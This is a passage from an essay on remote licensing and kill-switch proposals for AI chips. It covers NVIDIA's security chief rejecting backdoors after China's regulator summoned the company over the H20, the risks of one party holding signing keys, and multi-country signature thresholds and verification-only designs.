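A government that valued victory twice as much as the status quo would get 1.35 from the same calculation and have a clear reason to cheat. The argument therefore depends heavily on how governments see the risks, and the chips cannot change that.

### NVIDIA's objection

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA on 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the US had allowed H20 sales to China to resume, and demanded an explanation with supporting documents. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, reported that the regulator also pointed to US lawmakers' calls for location tracking. According to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law.

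The week after its initial denial, NVIDIA published a longer statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies its author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer. Reber writes that NVIDIA's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches, which would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", create single points of failure and damage trust in American technology. He compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

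Reber is right that licences would create a new target. An attacker who stole the signing key could approve forbidden work, but could not use it to switch off a chip that already had a valid licence. To shut chips down, an attacker would have to destroy the keys or stop new licences from reaching the chips. Either attack could affect a very large number of chips at once, and Petrie acknowledges that losing every copy of the keys would disable the chips permanently.

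Backup keys and longer licences reduce this danger. But if a licence lasted a month, a regulator might have to wait a month for a smuggled chip to stop.

Reber also compares kill switches to the Clipper chip, which had a back door for the government. CNAS agrees that Clipper was badly designed, but argues that a well-designed licence would not give anyone access to the user's data. A licence that the owner knew about would not be a secret back door either, but the owner still could not remove it, and Reber objects to that too.

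He considers optional software acceptable if customers control it. NVIDIA's requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence tests that position because those customers can no longer choose freely, although the software tracks chips rather than disabling them.

NVIDIA has a commercial reason to oppose any feature that might put off foreign buyers, and its denial is hard to check because most of its firmware is closed. The public evidence does not show that the H20 can be disabled remotely. But Petrie's firmware design suggests that a chipmaker could add a licence check to some chips after selling them, so a Chinese buyer might worry about future updates even if NVIDIA's denial was true.

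### Who would hold the keys?

Even an authority that never lost its keys could misuse them. It could stop a company's work by refusing to renew a licence, which takes almost no effort and requires no court order or police raid. struct (2024), a blog critical of the RAND and CNAS proposals, compares them to digital rights management, which publishers use to control what customers do with films and software they have bought.

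The danger is greater between countries. If the US alone signed the licences, it could threaten to shut down a foreign data centre during an unrelated trade dispute. Ansari considers this political problem harder than the engineering and expects many states to reject such a system.

One reply is to split the authority among several parties. The choice of how many must sign has opposite effects on cheating and coercion:

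| Signatures needed from nine countries | Countries needed to approve forbidden use | Countries needed to shut everyone down |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 9 |
| Six | 6 | 4 |
| Nine | 9 | 1 |

Requiring all nine signatures would give every country a veto over everyone's chips, while requiring only one would let any country evade the rule by licensing itself. A middle threshold avoids both problems, but an alliance of four countries could still cut off the rest.

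Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting this power with a permanent set of allowed uses, which they compare to a bill of rights. Without a licence, a chip could still work in a small cluster or run models that the parties had already approved. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in these permanent rules. If an approved model later turned out to be dangerous, owners could keep running it.

They also want the whole design to be open source, possibly based on Caliptra, so that rival states could look for back doors. Inspectors could check sample chips against the published design and monitor the factories that made the rest. This would address Chinese concerns much better than a statement from NVIDIA, but the company and the US government would have to let foreign experts examine the design and production of some of their most valuable technology.

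Countries that cannot agree on who should hold the keys could use flexHEGs only for verification. The chips would report how they had been used but would never block any use. This would remove the danger of a remote shutdown, but a country that broke the agreement would keep its working chips, and the others would have to decide how to respond.
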